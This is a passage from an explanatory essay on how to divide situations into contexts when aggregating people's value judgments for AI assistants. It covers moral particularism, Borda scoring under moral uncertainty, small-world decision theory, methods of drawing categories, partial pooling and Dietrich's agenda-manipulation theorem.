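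If Dancy is right, any context that people define by a list of features may contain cases where one of those features counts against an action it usually supports, or the reverse. People can split the context to handle the exceptions they know about, but further circumstances can produce new exceptions within each half, so no finite list of categories would be enough.

A finite partition always exists, since we could put every case that calls for bluntness in one context and every other case in a second. But nobody could sort a new case without already knowing whether it calls for bluntness, so the partition wouldn't help anyone decide. The particularist's claim has to be about categories that people can apply before they know the answer.

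Generalists, who think morality rests on principles, can accept the examples and deny that they refute principles. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue in *Principled Ethics* (2006) that a principle can state its own exceptions, for instance that pleasure is a reason for an act unless it is pleasure in someone's suffering. A generalist can also redescribe the feature so that it always counts the same way. Getting the book to its rightful owner, for example, counts in favour of an act in both versions of the story. Examples alone are unlikely to settle the dispute, because a particularist can always add a circumstance to the example, and a generalist can always respond by adding a clause to the principle.

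However, the number of contexts grows quickly as clauses are added. Ten yes-or-no features that might interact have 1,024 possible combinations, and thirty have more than a billion. Even if a finite partition exists, it may be far too large for a group to vote on context by context.

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith objected in 2000 that people learn from a limited number of examples to tell right from wrong, then apply what they learned to new cases. That would be a mystery if right acts had no descriptive pattern in common. The argument is good evidence that a pattern exists but weaker evidence that anyone can write it down, since people also learn to recognise faces and can't state the rule they use.

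Dancy himself allows for *default reasons*, which count in one direction unless something switches them off. John Horty's *Reasons as Defaults* (2012) develops a logic of such reasons, in which further information can defeat a conclusion that a default supported. Mark Lance and Margaret Little likewise defend moral generalisations that tolerate exceptions, which they explain by how the exceptional cases differ from the conditions in which the generalisation holds.

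A workable policy for a group might be to treat all code reviews as one context by default, until someone identifies a feature that changes the verdict. The group then adds contexts only as people find exceptions. This disadvantages people whose exception nobody has noticed yet, because they get the default answer.

### Counting options

The problem has an exact version in work on *moral uncertainty*, which asks what someone should do when they don't know which moral theory is correct. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) treats the theories as voters and weights each theory's vote by the person's credence in it. For theories that rank options without saying how much better one is than another, it recommends the Borda score. An option's Borda score under a theory is the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it.

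In their example, a runaway train is about to kill five people. Sophie can do nothing, flick a switch to divert the train onto another track, where it will kill one person, or push a large man onto the track, which kills him and stops the train. She has 40% credence in utilitarianism, which ranks flicking the switch first, pushing the man second and doing nothing last. She has 30% credence in a simple Kantian theory, which ranks doing nothing first and the other two options equal. She has 30% credence in a more sophisticated Kantian theory, which ranks doing nothing first, flicking the switch second and pushing the man last.

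Then Sophie notices that she can flick the switch to the left or to the right. The direction makes no moral difference.

| | One way to flick | Two ways to flick | Two ways, with a measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.4 | **0.6** | 0.13 |
| Flick the switch | **0.5** | 0.5 each | **0.17** each |
| Push the man | −0.9 | −1.6 | −0.30 |

The winner changes from flicking the switch in the first column to doing nothing in the second, because splitting the option of flicking the switch adds another option that both Kantian theories rank below doing nothing. Near-duplicate replies similarly changed the winner in reward models.

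To fix this, MacAskill and colleagues add a *measure*, which gives every option a size, with the sizes adding up to 1. When an option splits, its parts share its size. An option's score is then the total size of the options below it minus the total size of those above it. In the last column, each of the three original options has a size of one-third, so the two ways of flicking the switch have one-sixth each. The scores are the same as they would be with a single switch option.

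The sizes themselves still matter. If pushing the man has size $p$, then

$$\text{score(switch)} - \text{score(nothing)} = 0.7p - 0.2,$$

whatever the sizes of the other two options. Flicking the switch wins only if $p$ is greater than 2/7, or about 0.29. Plain counting makes pushing one of three options at first and one of four after the split, which takes $p$ from 0.33 to 0.25 and explains the reversal. Sophie no longer has to count her options, but she has to say how big each one is.

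In the 2014 interview *Will MacAskill on normative uncertainty*, MacAskill illustrates size by comparing "drinking tea tomorrow" with drinking tea left-handed tomorrow at 3pm, which is clearly a smaller part of what might happen. That comparison is easy because one option contains the other, but flicking a switch and pushing a man don't overlap, so their sizes can't be compared this way. If size depended on how many ways there are to do something, a longer railing would make pushing the man a larger option by offering more places to push from, and its length could decide whether Sophie should flick the switch.

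Some theories do quantify how much better one option is than another, but in units that can't be compared with another theory's. MacAskill and colleagues rescale these theories so that their scores have the same variance, or spread. They argue that this gives theories equal influence when they have equal credence. This method also needs a measure over the options. In their example, one theory scores four options 18, 16, 6 and 0, and another scores them 10, 4, 4 and 22. Both sets have a variance of 54. If the last option is split into two equivalent ones, the variances become 59.2 and 66.2, so the second theory's scores must shrink by about 5% relative to the first's. With 61% credence in the second theory, the last option ranks highest before the split and the first option ranks highest after it.

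### One decision or all possible decisions

Scores also depend on which options the comparison includes. A *narrow* score compares an option only with the alternatives available in that decision, while a *broad* score compares it with every possible option.

Narrow scores can change when a losing option disappears. In *Moral Uncertainty*, a manager called Jason is choosing between three job applicants and is unsure which considerations are morally relevant. He has 30% credence in a view that ranks them A, B, C, 30% in one that ranks them B, C, A, and 40% in one that ranks them C, A, B. If applicants get one point for each applicant ranked below them, weighted by Jason's credence in each view, A scores 1.0, B scores 0.9 and C scores 1.1, so C gets the job. If A withdraws, B beats C by 60% to 40%, although B and C are still ranked in the same order under each view. Rethink Priorities' *We should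 be more uncertain about cause prioritization* compared methods of aggregating moral views about charitable causes and found that small changes to the set of projects could radically change the results.

Broad scores avoid that problem but can let a tiny credence decide. Suppose someone has 99% credence in a theory that ranks A just above B, and 1% in a theory that ranks B far above A. Under the first theory, A is better than 50.1% of all possible options and B is better than 50%. Under the second, A is better than 10% and B is better than 90%. The weighted averages are

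$$A:\ 0.99 \times 50.1 + 0.01 \times 10 \approx 49.7, \qquad B:\ 0.99 \times 50 + 0.01 \times 90 = 50.4,$$

so B wins. The 99% and 1% credences come from MacAskill's interview, and the rankings among all possible options are made up for illustration. MacAskill objects that broad scoring fakes information about strength that the theories don't contain. Broad scores are also hard to use, since nobody knows where an option ranks among all possible options. MacAskill and colleagues tentatively prefer narrow scores.

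That choice can cause problems over a series of decisions. Gustafsson, in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, argues that the Borda rule and variance normalisation can both recommend a sequence of choices that is worse, according to every theory, than the opposite choices. Suppose there are three equally credible theories and three decisions between X and Y. In each decision, a different theory rates X 3 points above Y, while the other two rate Y 1 point above X. Narrow scoring rescales each decision separately, which makes every theory's gap the same size when there are only two options. Y therefore wins each decision by two theories to one. But by each theory's scoring, choosing Y every time gains 2 points and loses 3, so choosing X every time would have been better. Rescaling once across all three decisions would keep the 3-to-1 ratio and choose X. A group that rescales its members'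 judgments separately in each context runs the same risk.

### Small worlds

How outcomes are described can matter as much as how options are described. Leonard Savage, who gave expected utility theory its classic form in 1954, noted that any choice has countless possible outcomes. Someone who accepts a safe million dollars may still fall ill, lose the money in a lawsuit or live happily for decades. People therefore reason about a *small world*, a simplified version of the decision, instead of the *grand world* that includes everything they care about. Binmore recalls in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2017) that Savage called it "preposterous" to apply the theory outside a small world.

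Expected utility gives the same answer at both levels, provided that each merged outcome gets the probability-weighted average of its parts. The reason is the same as for added scores with fixed weights. Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, show that the answer can change under *risk-weighted expected utility*, a theory that Lara Buchak developed to allow for extra caution. It starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. Their example squares the probability. A gamble with equal chances of 0, 1 and 2 is then worth

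$$0 + \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^2 \times 1 + \left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^2 \times 1 = \tfrac{5}{9}.$$

Now merge the two lower outcomes. By themselves they form an even chance of 0 or 1, which is worth $(1/2)^2 = 1/4$. The gamble becomes a two-thirds chance of 1/4 and a one-third chance of 2, which is worth

$$\tfrac{1}{4} + \left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^2 \times \tfrac{7}{4} = \tfrac{4}{9}.$$

A person who uses this rule should choose the gamble over a guaranteed 1/2 under the finer description, but refuse it under the coarser one.

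Thoma and Weisberg find the same kind of reversal in the example that motivated Buchak's theory. Many people prefer a certain million dollars to a gamble with an 89% chance of a million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. With plausible utilities, the squared rule also ranks the million higher, giving it a value of 1 and the gamble 0.9901. But when Thoma and Weisberg replace each prize with a spread of outcomes, to allow for luck in the rest of life, even the million has an uncertain outcome, and the rule ranks the gamble higher, at about 0.900 to 0.887.

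Even with expected utility, people can give a merged outcome the wrong value, because the right average depends on the details that merging leaves out. Someone who votes on "code review" has to estimate an average over all code reviews, but may think only of the last few they took part in.

One response is to stop looking for a uniquely correct small world. Gyntelberg and Hansen (2009), in *Subjective Expected Utility Theory with "Small Worlds"*, model a small world as something the decision maker creates for each situation from the events that seem relevant. Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, treats an expected-utility analysis as an argument by analogy that compares a real decision to a gambler's in a pure game of chance, and some of these analogies are more convincing than others. On this view, one division of situations can be better than another even if none is correct, but people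 still need a way to tell which is better.

### Standards for a better division

A natural proposal is to separate cases only where a feature makes a causal difference. This would help with John Smith's case, since tuberculosis probably affects how Madeira's climate acts on his health and his nationality probably doesn't. *The propensity theory* (2007) proposes a solution of this kind to the reference class problem, using Judea Pearl's theory of causality. For values, though, someone first has to decide which effects count. Bereavement may change how a blunt review affects the programmer's mood but not how quickly they fix the bug, and choosing between those outcomes is already a value judgment. Some features also matter apart from any effect, such as whether the programmer asked for frankness. And a feature can change people's judgments without justifying the change, as the wording of a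 question often does.

Under another standard, *stability*, a group can stop dividing a context once further divisions no longer change the verdict. This is a weaker requirement than equal frequencies in every part, because a majority can shrink from 80% to 60% and still be a majority. The group still can't test every possible division, and if Anscombe and Dancy are right, someone can always think of one that would reverse the verdict. Small samples also create false reversals. Suppose 60% of people want bluntness in every kind of code review, and the group splits code review into five kinds and asks five randomly chosen people about each. Each kind then has a 32% chance of showing a majority for gentleness, and there is an 85% chance that at least one of the five will. The group would usually conclude that it should keep dividing, even though the kinds don't differ.

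The third candidate is *acceptability to the people affected*. T. M. Scanlon argued in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that an act is wrong if every principle permitting it is one that someone could reasonably reject. Applied to contexts, the test would be whether anyone could reasonably object to having their case grouped with the others. The bereaved programmer could object to being covered by a rule for ordinary code reviews, and the objection would be a reason to separate the cases even if bluntness did no measurable harm. But people can often see which division would give them the answer they want, so their objections may really be about the verdict. They may also disagree about which objections are reasonable. If the group settles that disagreement by a vote, it has to decide whether to vote once on all objections or separately on each kind, which again requires dividing situations.

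## Who draws the categories, and by what method

Since philosophers have no agreed standard for dividing situations, the contexts in a working system depend on who draws them and what information they use. Designers commonly use six methods and often combine them.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Who sets the boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written list | A theory, or the designers' experience | A fixed set of categories | Designers |
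| Participation | People's accounts of their own situations | Categories in the participants' words | Participants, within limits the organisers set |
| Labelling by a language model | Texts of cases, descriptions of categories | A label for each case | The model and whoever writes the descriptions |
| Clustering | Ratings or judgments of many cases | Groups of similar cases | Whoever defines similarity |
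| Learned weights | People's choices and features of each situation | A rule that turns features into value weights | Whoever selects the features |
| Institutional categories | Statutes, professional codes | Categories with official tests for membership | Legislators, courts, professional bodies |

### Lists written by designers

In *Contextual Moral Value Alignment Through Context-Based Aggregation*, Dognin, Rios and colleagues (2024) took their five values from moral foundations theory, which traces moral judgments to care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They trained five copies of a language model, one per value. Each copy answers the user's question, and another model merges the five answers according to a profile of how strongly the user holds each value. "Context" here mainly means the user, so two people can get different answers to the same question. The system does not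 sort situations into categories such as code review or grief.

The training raised the share of answers that conformed to care from 74.7% to 96.7%, as judged by a classifier. But the same classifier had supplied the training signal, so the increase mostly shows that the model learned to produce answers the classifier accepts. The merged answers also scored highest on ROUGE, which measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer. ROUGE can therefore give similar scores to opposite advice, such as "you should tell her" and "you should not tell her".

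In *Contextual Value Alignment via Multilayer Combinatorial Fusion*, Wu, Bouneffouf and Hsu (2026) keep the five values but combine them differently. They break the five answers into single moral claims, pair the claims up, and score each pair on each value. They then combine the five sets of scores in all 26 possible groups of two or more, using four formulas, which gives 104 new sets. They keep five sets that differ strongly from the rest and repeat the process until little difference remains. Two of the formulas weight each value by how much its scores differ from the others', so these weights come from a statistical property of the scores, not from anyone's view of what matters in the situation.

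A written list takes little work to make and is easy to inspect, but it covers only what its authors included. Wu and colleagues leave out liberty, a proposed sixth foundation, because researchers still dispute whether it is distinct. A user who finds a piece of advice too controlling can express that objection only through one of the other five values.

### Categories from participants

*Co-Constructing Alignment* (Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues, January 2026) reported on four workshops with 12 academics who used language models in their research. The academics first kept diaries of responses that didn't fit the situation. One had asked for publications on movements against slavery and received mostly American material. Another had asked a chatbot how to protect distressed research participants and received a response objecting that leaving out people in the middle of a mental health crisis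 would neglect part of their lived experience.

The organisers provided no list of values. Each group sorted its own examples into clusters, chose one problem to work on and wrote a goal. One group wanted a model that would help researchers work carefully with vulnerable people. Designers listing research tasks might have thought of literature searches and study design, but could easily have missed work with vulnerable people as a category.

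Participants struggled to identify the value at stake in a bad response, and then to turn that value into a change to the system. Several of their proposals stayed abstract. Some preferred to use the model less, or had no interest in learning how to correct it. The researchers warn against shifting this work onto users and insist that developers remain responsible for harm. The sample was small and came from the organisers' academic networks. The organisers had also chosen the broadest category, research assistance, before participants started their diaries.

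### Labels from a language model

A language model can sort far more cases than a workshop can. GPT-4, for example, named the contexts for the moral graph. *Policy Maps* (Lam, Bigham and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that lets people define categories and has a model sort cases into them. The tool displays examples of a model's behaviour as points on a map, with similar texts close together. The user names a category and defines it in a sentence or two, a language model finds matching cases, and the user revises the definition if the matches look wrong. The user can then attach rules, such as a warning for any message that contains both hate speech and a reference to mental health.

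Twelve safety specialists at Apple tried the tool on 400 messages and their summaries. They wrote 31 categories of their own, 28 of which were distinct. Specialists sometimes used the same name for different concepts. One defined bullying as abusive content intended to make someone feel bad, and another as content that affects the user's mental health. A clumsy joke could meet the second definition without meeting the first. Other categories depended on facts missing from the data, such as whether the user was a child or lived in Canada. No labelling method can recover such facts unless the text contains some evidence of them.

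In the researchers' test, the model found 99.2% of the cases that belonged to a category, but only 67.2% of the cases it selected really belonged. It selected an average of 12.5 of the 400 cases per category, so about four were wrong. That is acceptable when a person reviews the selection, but if the labels went straight into a vote, about a third of the judgments in a context would be about cases that don't belong there. Some of the errors reflect vague categories, since two of the researchers also disagreed about some labels. Their agreement with each other was 0.79, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance, and the model's agreement with them was 0.67 and 0.73.

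Suggesting new categories proved harder. Lam and colleagues hid eight of a dataset's 18 known categories and asked a model to propose what was missing. It recovered 40% in a single run and 72.5% over three runs. It repeatedly missed adult content and conspiracy theories, perhaps because the instructions asked for harms and these seemed less obviously harmful than violence.

### Clustering similar cases

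Software can group situations before anyone names the groups, but someone still has to decide what makes two situations similar. In *Grouping Situations Based on their Psychological Characteristics Gives Insight into Personal Values*, Kola, Jonker and colleagues (2020) asked 150 people to describe two recent situations each. The participants rated the 300 situations on eight characteristics, including duty, intellect, positivity and adversity. They also rated how much each situation promoted or harmed each of 21 values, from −10 to 10.

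The best automatic method produced only two groups, which overlapped heavily. Kola and colleagues then drew eight groups by hand, using the ratings of the situations' characteristics but not the ratings of the values. One group, high in duty and intellect and low in adversity, included work meetings, a couple discussing their finances and a course on surgical stitching. Situations in five of the eight groups promoted or harmed certain values significantly more than the other situations did.

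Some of these results are nearly true by definition. For example, situations high in positivity promoted pleasure, but a high positivity score means that people called the situation pleasant and joyous. The results for success are more informative. Success averaged 4.04 where duty and intellect were both high, 2.55 where only duty was high, 1.83 where only intellect was high, and 1.93 overall. The combination seems to matter, which a list of separate characteristics would not show.

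The boundaries are still somewhat arbitrary. "High" means at least 4 on a seven-point scale, and each score averages three answers, so changing one answer by one point can move a situation to a different group. Kola and colleagues also fitted the groups to these 300 situations and did not test them on others. The groups ranged in size from 10 to 77 situations.

Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Morality is Contextual*, cluster cases by people's verdicts instead of their features. They wrote 300 short scenarios about six actions, such as stealing and euthanasia, and 101 people said whether they would blame the person, support them or do neither. About 17 people judged each scenario. Within each action, the software compares a new scenario's split of verdicts with the average split in each existing group:

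$$D = \sum_r s_r \ln\frac{s_r}{c_r},$$

where $s_r$ is the share of people who gave verdict $r$ in the scenario and $c_r$ is that share in the group. If the smallest $D$ is below 0.12, the scenario joins that group. Otherwise it starts a new one. A second threshold determines when two groups merge.

In one scenario, a farmer shoots a stranger walking towards his barn late at night. The verdicts were 17.6% blame, 23.5% neutral and 58.8% support. The nearest group averaged 8.1%, 33.2% and 58.7%, so $D$ is about 0.06 and the scenario joins that group.

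Morlat and colleagues chose the thresholds using artificial data with 1,000 verdicts per case. With only 17 verdicts per case, chance matters much more. By a standard approximation, a scenario that truly belongs to a group has about a 13% probability of exceeding 0.12 through sampling error alone. Some of the contexts may therefore reflect who happened to answer. The method also groups two scenarios together if they split people in the same proportions, even if different people are on each side or their reasons differ.

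Clusters of verdicts can't classify a case that nobody has judged. A language model therefore lists descriptive features of each cluster, such as explicit consent in cases of euthanasia, and the software learns how well each feature predicts membership. The full system matched the majority verdict in about 60% of scenarios. Language models asked directly matched it in about 30%, which is no better than guessing among three possible verdicts. One of these models often failed to answer in the required form, while the largest rarely failed to do so and typically scored 44% to 46%. Unlike the language models, the system had also learned from the survey, so the comparison shows the value of survey data more clearly than the value of clustering.

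### Learning which features matter

A model can also learn directly how features of a situation change the weight people put on each value. Holgado-Sánchez, Ossowski and Billhardt (2025), in *An Architecture for Learning Context-based Value Systems*, propose this for choices such as which route to drive. An option $e$ has a score $G_i(e)$ for how well it serves value $i$, and context $c$ gives that value a weight $w_i(c)$. The total is

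$$A(c,e) = \sum_i w_i(c)\,G_i(e).$$

Suppose one route scores 0.8 on ecology and 0.4 on security, and another scores 0.3 and 0.7. If a driver weights ecology at 0.6 and security at 0.4 on a leisure trip, the first route has the higher weighted total, 0.64 to 0.46. If the weights on a business trip are 0.2 and 0.8, the second route has the higher total, 0.62 to 0.48.

Such a model might learn different weights for 9:00 and 9:01 if time of day is a feature. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues consider that unreasonable and suggest limiting the number of contexts that can have their own weights, for example by clustering or with explicit rules. They describe a design and report no experiments.

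The design assumes that everyone agrees on how ecological or secure each route is, and that these scores stay the same in every context. The contexts also depend on which features are recorded. If the data include the time of a trip but not its purpose, the model may learn that 9:00 on a weekday means a business trip, which would be wrong for a nurse driving home from a night shift.

### Categories from institutions

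Legislatures, courts and professions have already divided many situations into categories, often with written definitions and a way to challenge a classification. In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), the political philosopher Michael Walzer argued generally for respecting such divisions. He held that goods such as medical care and public office each have their own principles of distribution, which depend on what the goods mean to a society. Developers also have a practical reason to use legal categories. One of the Apple specialists told Lam and colleagues that adapting policies to differing local laws and sensitive topics was a central challenge.

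Institutions draw categories for their own purposes. In most American states, a 19-year-old can sign a contract but can't buy beer, so the law doesn't settle whether an assistant should treat that person as an adult. Categories drawn for older technology can also leave gaps. The main American health privacy law covers records held by a doctor or insurer, but usually not the same facts typed into a general-purpose chatbot.

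### Whose situations the categories fit

The night-shift nurse illustrates a more general complaint. In *Nothing Comes Without Its World*, Arzberger, Buijsman and colleagues argue that people's values are *situated*, which means they become definite only in particular circumstances. Two people who both value fairness may interpret it differently or rank it differently against other values. What serves fairness also varies by setting. To protect the worst-off, a lender may need to avoid approving loans that people can't repay, while a hospital may need to avoid missing diagnoses.

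On this view, definitions presented as universal tend to reflect the people who wrote them or labelled the data. The paper reports that half the annotators in one OpenAI project were Filipino or Bangladeshi, and that 68% of the evaluators in one Anthropic project were white. These figures show that annotators can differ from users, but they don't show how much a different group would have changed the results.

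The argument also applies to contexts. Designers separate situations where they notice a difference, so people whose circumstances differ in a way the designers missed get the verdict meant for a larger group. In an example from the paper, an annotator under acute stress prefers sympathy to practical advice, and training generalizes this to a preference for sympathy whenever anyone mentions stress. A category called "advice about stress" wouldn't help, because it would include both acute and ordinary stress. Designers who have mostly met ordinary work stress may never think to separate the two.

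The opposite approach, which keeps categories open-ended and has a model interpret each situation afresh, is very hard to audit. To check whether an assistant follows a vote about grief, an auditor has to know which conversations count as grief and whether the same conversation would get the same label tomorrow. Otherwise the developer can answer any complaint by saying the case belonged to another context. Lam and colleagues describe a related problem, though they don't address situated values. If a rule mentions medical questions without defining them, the model may apply it to every question about medicine when the rule's author meant only requests for advice. A written definition with examples makes the mismatch easier to find.

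Audits are a good reason to keep a record of the categories, but designers needn't be the only people who write them. A developer could publish numbered versions of the list, with definitions and example cases, and let users propose additions to the next version. *Nothing Comes Without Its World* explicitly accepts that the situated-values critique doesn't require a separate rule for every situation. People whose situation is missing from the list would still get a poor answer until the next revision. An audit checks only whether the model follows the list, so the developer would also need something like the workshop diaries to find out what the list lacks.

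### Fine or coarse contexts

Adding a context for every overlooked situation leaves fewer judgments in each. Suppose a group has 200 judgments and opinion is nearly evenly split. Pooling them all gives a standard error, a measure of typical sampling error, of about 3.5 percentage points. If the group divides them equally among ten contexts, each has 20 judgments and a standard error of about 11 points. With 50 contexts, each has four judgments and a standard error of 25 points.

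Whether a split is worth this loss depends on how much the contexts differ. Suppose $N$ judgments come equally from two kinds of case whose true shares are close to one-half and differ by $g$. A pooled estimate is off by $g/2$ for each kind and has a sampling variance of about $1/(4N)$. Separate estimates have no such bias, but twice the variance. Splitting gives a smaller average squared error if

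$$\frac{g^2}{4} + \frac{1}{4N} > \frac{1}{2N}, \qquad \text{that is, if} \qquad g > \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

With 100 judgments, the two kinds must differ by more than 10 points. With 25 judgments, they must differ by more than 20.

A group can also choose something between splitting and pooling. Statisticians call this *partial pooling*. It combines the average from a small context with the average from a larger category:

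$$\text{estimate} = \frac{n \times \text{local average} + k \times \text{overall average}}{n + k}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of judgments in the small context, and $k$ sets how strongly the larger category counts. Suppose four people judge how an assistant should review code for a recently bereaved programmer, and one of them, or 25%, wants it to be blunt. Among code reviews in general, 60% want bluntness. With $k = 8$, the estimate is

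$$\frac{4 \times 25\% + 8 \times 60\%}{4 + 8} = \frac{580\%}{12} \approx 48\%.$$

Gentleness wins narrowly. At $k = 10$ the two manners tie, and with any higher $k$ bluntness wins.

Using $k$ is equivalent to adding $k$ imaginary judgments to the small context, split in the same proportions as the larger category. If $k$ is zero, the estimate depends only on the small context's own judgments, as in within-context aggregation. As $k$ grows, the estimate approaches the overall figure. The estimate keeps a fraction $n/(n+k)$ of the difference between the local average and the overall figure, which is one-third in the example. Even if all four people wanted gentleness, the estimate for bluntness would fall only to 40%. With 40 judgments and the same 25% local average, the estimate would keep five-sixths of the difference and be about 31%.

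$k$ therefore determines how much evidence from a small context is needed to outweigh the overall majority. If everyone asked about bereaved programmers wanted gentleness, two judgments would be enough to overturn the 60% majority at $k = 8$, but it would take 21 at $k = 100$. Overturning a 90% majority would take seven judgments at $k = 8$ and 81 at $k = 100$.

The group can base $k$ on how much contexts really differ. In the standard statistical model behind the formula, the true shares vary around the overall share $m$ with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{m(1-m)/(k+1)}$. For an overall share of 60%, $k = 8$ corresponds to a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points, and $k = 100$ to about 5. The group could estimate this spread from contexts with plenty of judgments. But rare contexts may also be unusual, in which case a $k$ that suits the common contexts pulls the rare ones too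 far towards the majority.

Partial pooling also gives up independence across contexts, which is reasonable if the same values underlie the judgments in each. But the group still has to choose the larger category. If it pools the four judgments with judgments from conversations about grief, where only 10% wanted bluntness, the estimate is 15% instead of 48%. With 40 judgments, the two estimates would be much closer, at 22.5% and 30.8%.

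## Manipulating the result by redrawing the categories

Whoever draws the categories can often decide the result, even if everyone votes sincerely. Suppose the ten people from the earlier example consider code review for novices and for experts. Four want the assistant to be blunt with novices, and eight want it to be blunt with experts. If the group decides the two contexts separately, novices get gentle reviews by 6 to 4 and experts get blunt ones by 8 to 2. If someone merges the contexts and pools the judgments, bluntness wins by 12 to 8, and novices get blunt reviews too.

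Let $m_c$ be the number of votes for bluntness in context $c$ minus the number for gentleness. A merged category $C$ gets bluntness if

$$\sum_{c \in C} m_c > 0.$$

The margin is −2 for novices and +6 for experts, so the experts' surplus outweighs the novices' deficit and could outweigh a second deficit of the same size, but a third would produce a tie. An organiser who wants bluntness to win in as many contexts as possible can merge all the contexts where it already wins, then add the others in order of how narrowly it loses, stopping before the total margin reaches zero. No other partition gives bluntness more contexts, because the margins of all the contexts that end up with bluntness must add up to more than zero. This limits manipulation, since bluntness can't win everywhere unless most of the judgments favour it.

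The organiser can also choose how to pose the merged question. Between two and four of the ten people want bluntness with both novices and experts, and at most two want gentleness with both. If a single policy could pass only when most of the ten people wanted it in both contexts, neither manner would pass.

### Organisers, participants and users

Organisers have the most power over categories, because they can choose any partition and may have seen the votes. They can also have honest reasons for merging categories. For example, the assistant may be unable to tell novices from experts.

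Participants can vote sincerely in every context and still lobby for a partition that favours them. The merger changes only what novices get, so the four people who want blunt reviews for novices gain from it and the other six lose. If all ten voted on the merger and cared only about its results, it would fail by 6 to 4. Lobbying is more dangerous when a smaller committee decides on the categories and one side is better represented on it.

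Users can't change the categories, but they can describe a case so that it falls into the one they prefer. For example, a novice who wants a blunt review can claim to be a senior engineer. A false description usually affects a single reply, and in this example it may do no harm. False descriptions matter more if the category protects someone, as when a child claims to be an adult, or if developers later treat the mislabelled conversations as evidence of what experts want.

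### Voting on premises or on conclusions

When a verdict depends on several conditions, organisers can ask people to vote on the conditions or on the verdict. Suppose three judges must decide whether a gardener broke a contract by mowing over some roses. He is liable only if he mowed over them and the contract forbade it.

| | Did he do it? | Did the contract forbid it? | Is he liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
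| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

In *premise-based* voting, the court votes on the two conditions and draws the conclusion from the results, so the gardener is liable. In *conclusion-based* voting, each judge votes on liability directly, so he isn't liable. This conflict is the *doctrinal paradox*, and it can occur even with large majorities. If a different fifth of a group rejects each of three conditions, 80% accept each condition but only 40% accept all three.

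The same thing can happen when people decide whether a case belongs in a category. Three reviewers could disagree in this way about whether a user was recently bereaved and whether the conversation concerns the loss. Voting on each question separately would then put the conversation under grief, but voting directly on the category would not.

Premise-based voting gives the court reasons that support its verdict, but it lets judges gain by voting insincerely. Judge 2 thinks the gardener isn't liable, and could get that verdict by falsely denying that the contract forbade the mowing. Under conclusion-based voting, no judge in the example could gain by voting insincerely, but the court would reject liability even though each ground for it had majority support.

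### Dietrich's theorem

Majority votes on premises can imply a conclusion that most members reject, so a chair can reverse a verdict by putting the premises to the vote instead. *Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation* (Dietrich, 2016) gives the example of a chair who wants a central bank's board to conclude that prices will rise, but knows that most members disagree. The chair removes the question about inflation and has the board vote on whether the economy will grow and whether growth implies inflation.

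| Question | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will prices rise? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Will the economy grow? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does growth imply inflation? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The board accepts both new claims, which together entail that prices will rise. Every member has voted sincerely. The chair may be sincere too, since the trick works whether the chair expects inflation or only wants higher interest rates.

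Dietrich asks which procedures would prevent this. The *scope* of an agenda is everything that any complete and consistent set of answers to its questions would settle. Two agendas are *equivalent* if they have the same scope, so they pose the same problem in different words. For example, the judges could vote on the two conditions or on the four possible combinations of answers to them. These agendas are equivalent, but majority voting treats them differently. On the first agenda, the court accepts both conditions. On the second, each judge accepts a different combination, so a majority rejects each of the four, although one must be true.

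Dietrich defines three kinds of *agenda-insensitivity*, all on the assumption that people's own opinions stay the same when the agenda changes.

| Kind | What a change of agenda can't reverse | Agendas for which no acceptable rule exists |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Answers to questions on both agendas | Those with dense logical links, such as rankings of three or more options |
| Full | Anything both agendas settle | All those with more than one question |
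| Focal | Anything both agendas settle and everyone accepts | None |
| Basic and focal together | Both of the above | Nearly all those with more than two questions |

An unacceptable rule here is one that always follows the same person or ignores everyone's opinions. The basic and focal rows also assume that if all members give identical answers, the group adopts them. Even full insensitivity, taken literally, doesn't cover the bank's case if prices can rise without growth. If the board had denied growth, its answers would not have determined whether there would be inflation, so the new agenda doesn't settle the question of inflation in the required sense.

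Basic insensitivity requires independence, because otherwise the chair could change the group's answer to one question by adding or removing others. It also requires *coherence*, which means that when the chair adds questions, members must have at least one way to answer them that leaves the group's earlier answers unchanged. Full insensitivity extends both requirements to everything in an agenda's scope.

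Focal insensitivity requires *implicit consensus preservation*, which means that if every member's answers entail a claim, the group's answers must entail it too, even if nobody voted on it. Each member's answers entail that at least one member's complete set of answers is entirely right, so the group's answers must also entail this. The group's complete set of answers must therefore match at least one member's.

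Dietrich proves that, for almost all agendas and groups of three or more people, a rule that satisfies both independence and implicit consensus preservation must be a dictatorship. The theorem covers rules that accept any consistent answers from the members and always return complete, consistent answers for the group. One exception is a *nested* agenda, where each claim entails the next, as with "prices will rise by at most 1%", "by at most 2%" and so on. Each member then has a cut-off point, and the majority's answers are those of the member with the median cut-off. The other exception is an agenda with at most two questions, where at least one member always shares all the majority's answers because any two majorities overlap.

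That argument fails with three questions. Suppose three people vote on whether an assistant should be gentle or blunt in each of three contexts, and each person wants it to be gentle in one context and blunt in the other two.

| | Code review | Homework help | Business plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | Blunt | Blunt | Gentle |
| Person 2 | Blunt | Gentle | Blunt |
| Person 3 | Gentle | Blunt | Blunt |
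| Majority | Blunt | Blunt | Blunt |

All three people agree that the assistant should be gentle in at least one context, but majority voting makes it blunt in all of them. Within-context aggregation is independent, so by the theorem it can't always preserve such a consensus unless one person dictates the answers.

How much this matters depends on what people care about. If they judge each context on its merits, two of the three get their way in each one, and their agreement about the overall pattern is a coincidence. If they want gentleness in at least one context for its own sake, the outcome disappoints everyone. Implicit consensus preservation is also a demanding requirement. If everyone ranks the same option second but people disagree about the first, the group must rank it second too, whereas the Borda score can rank such a compromise first.

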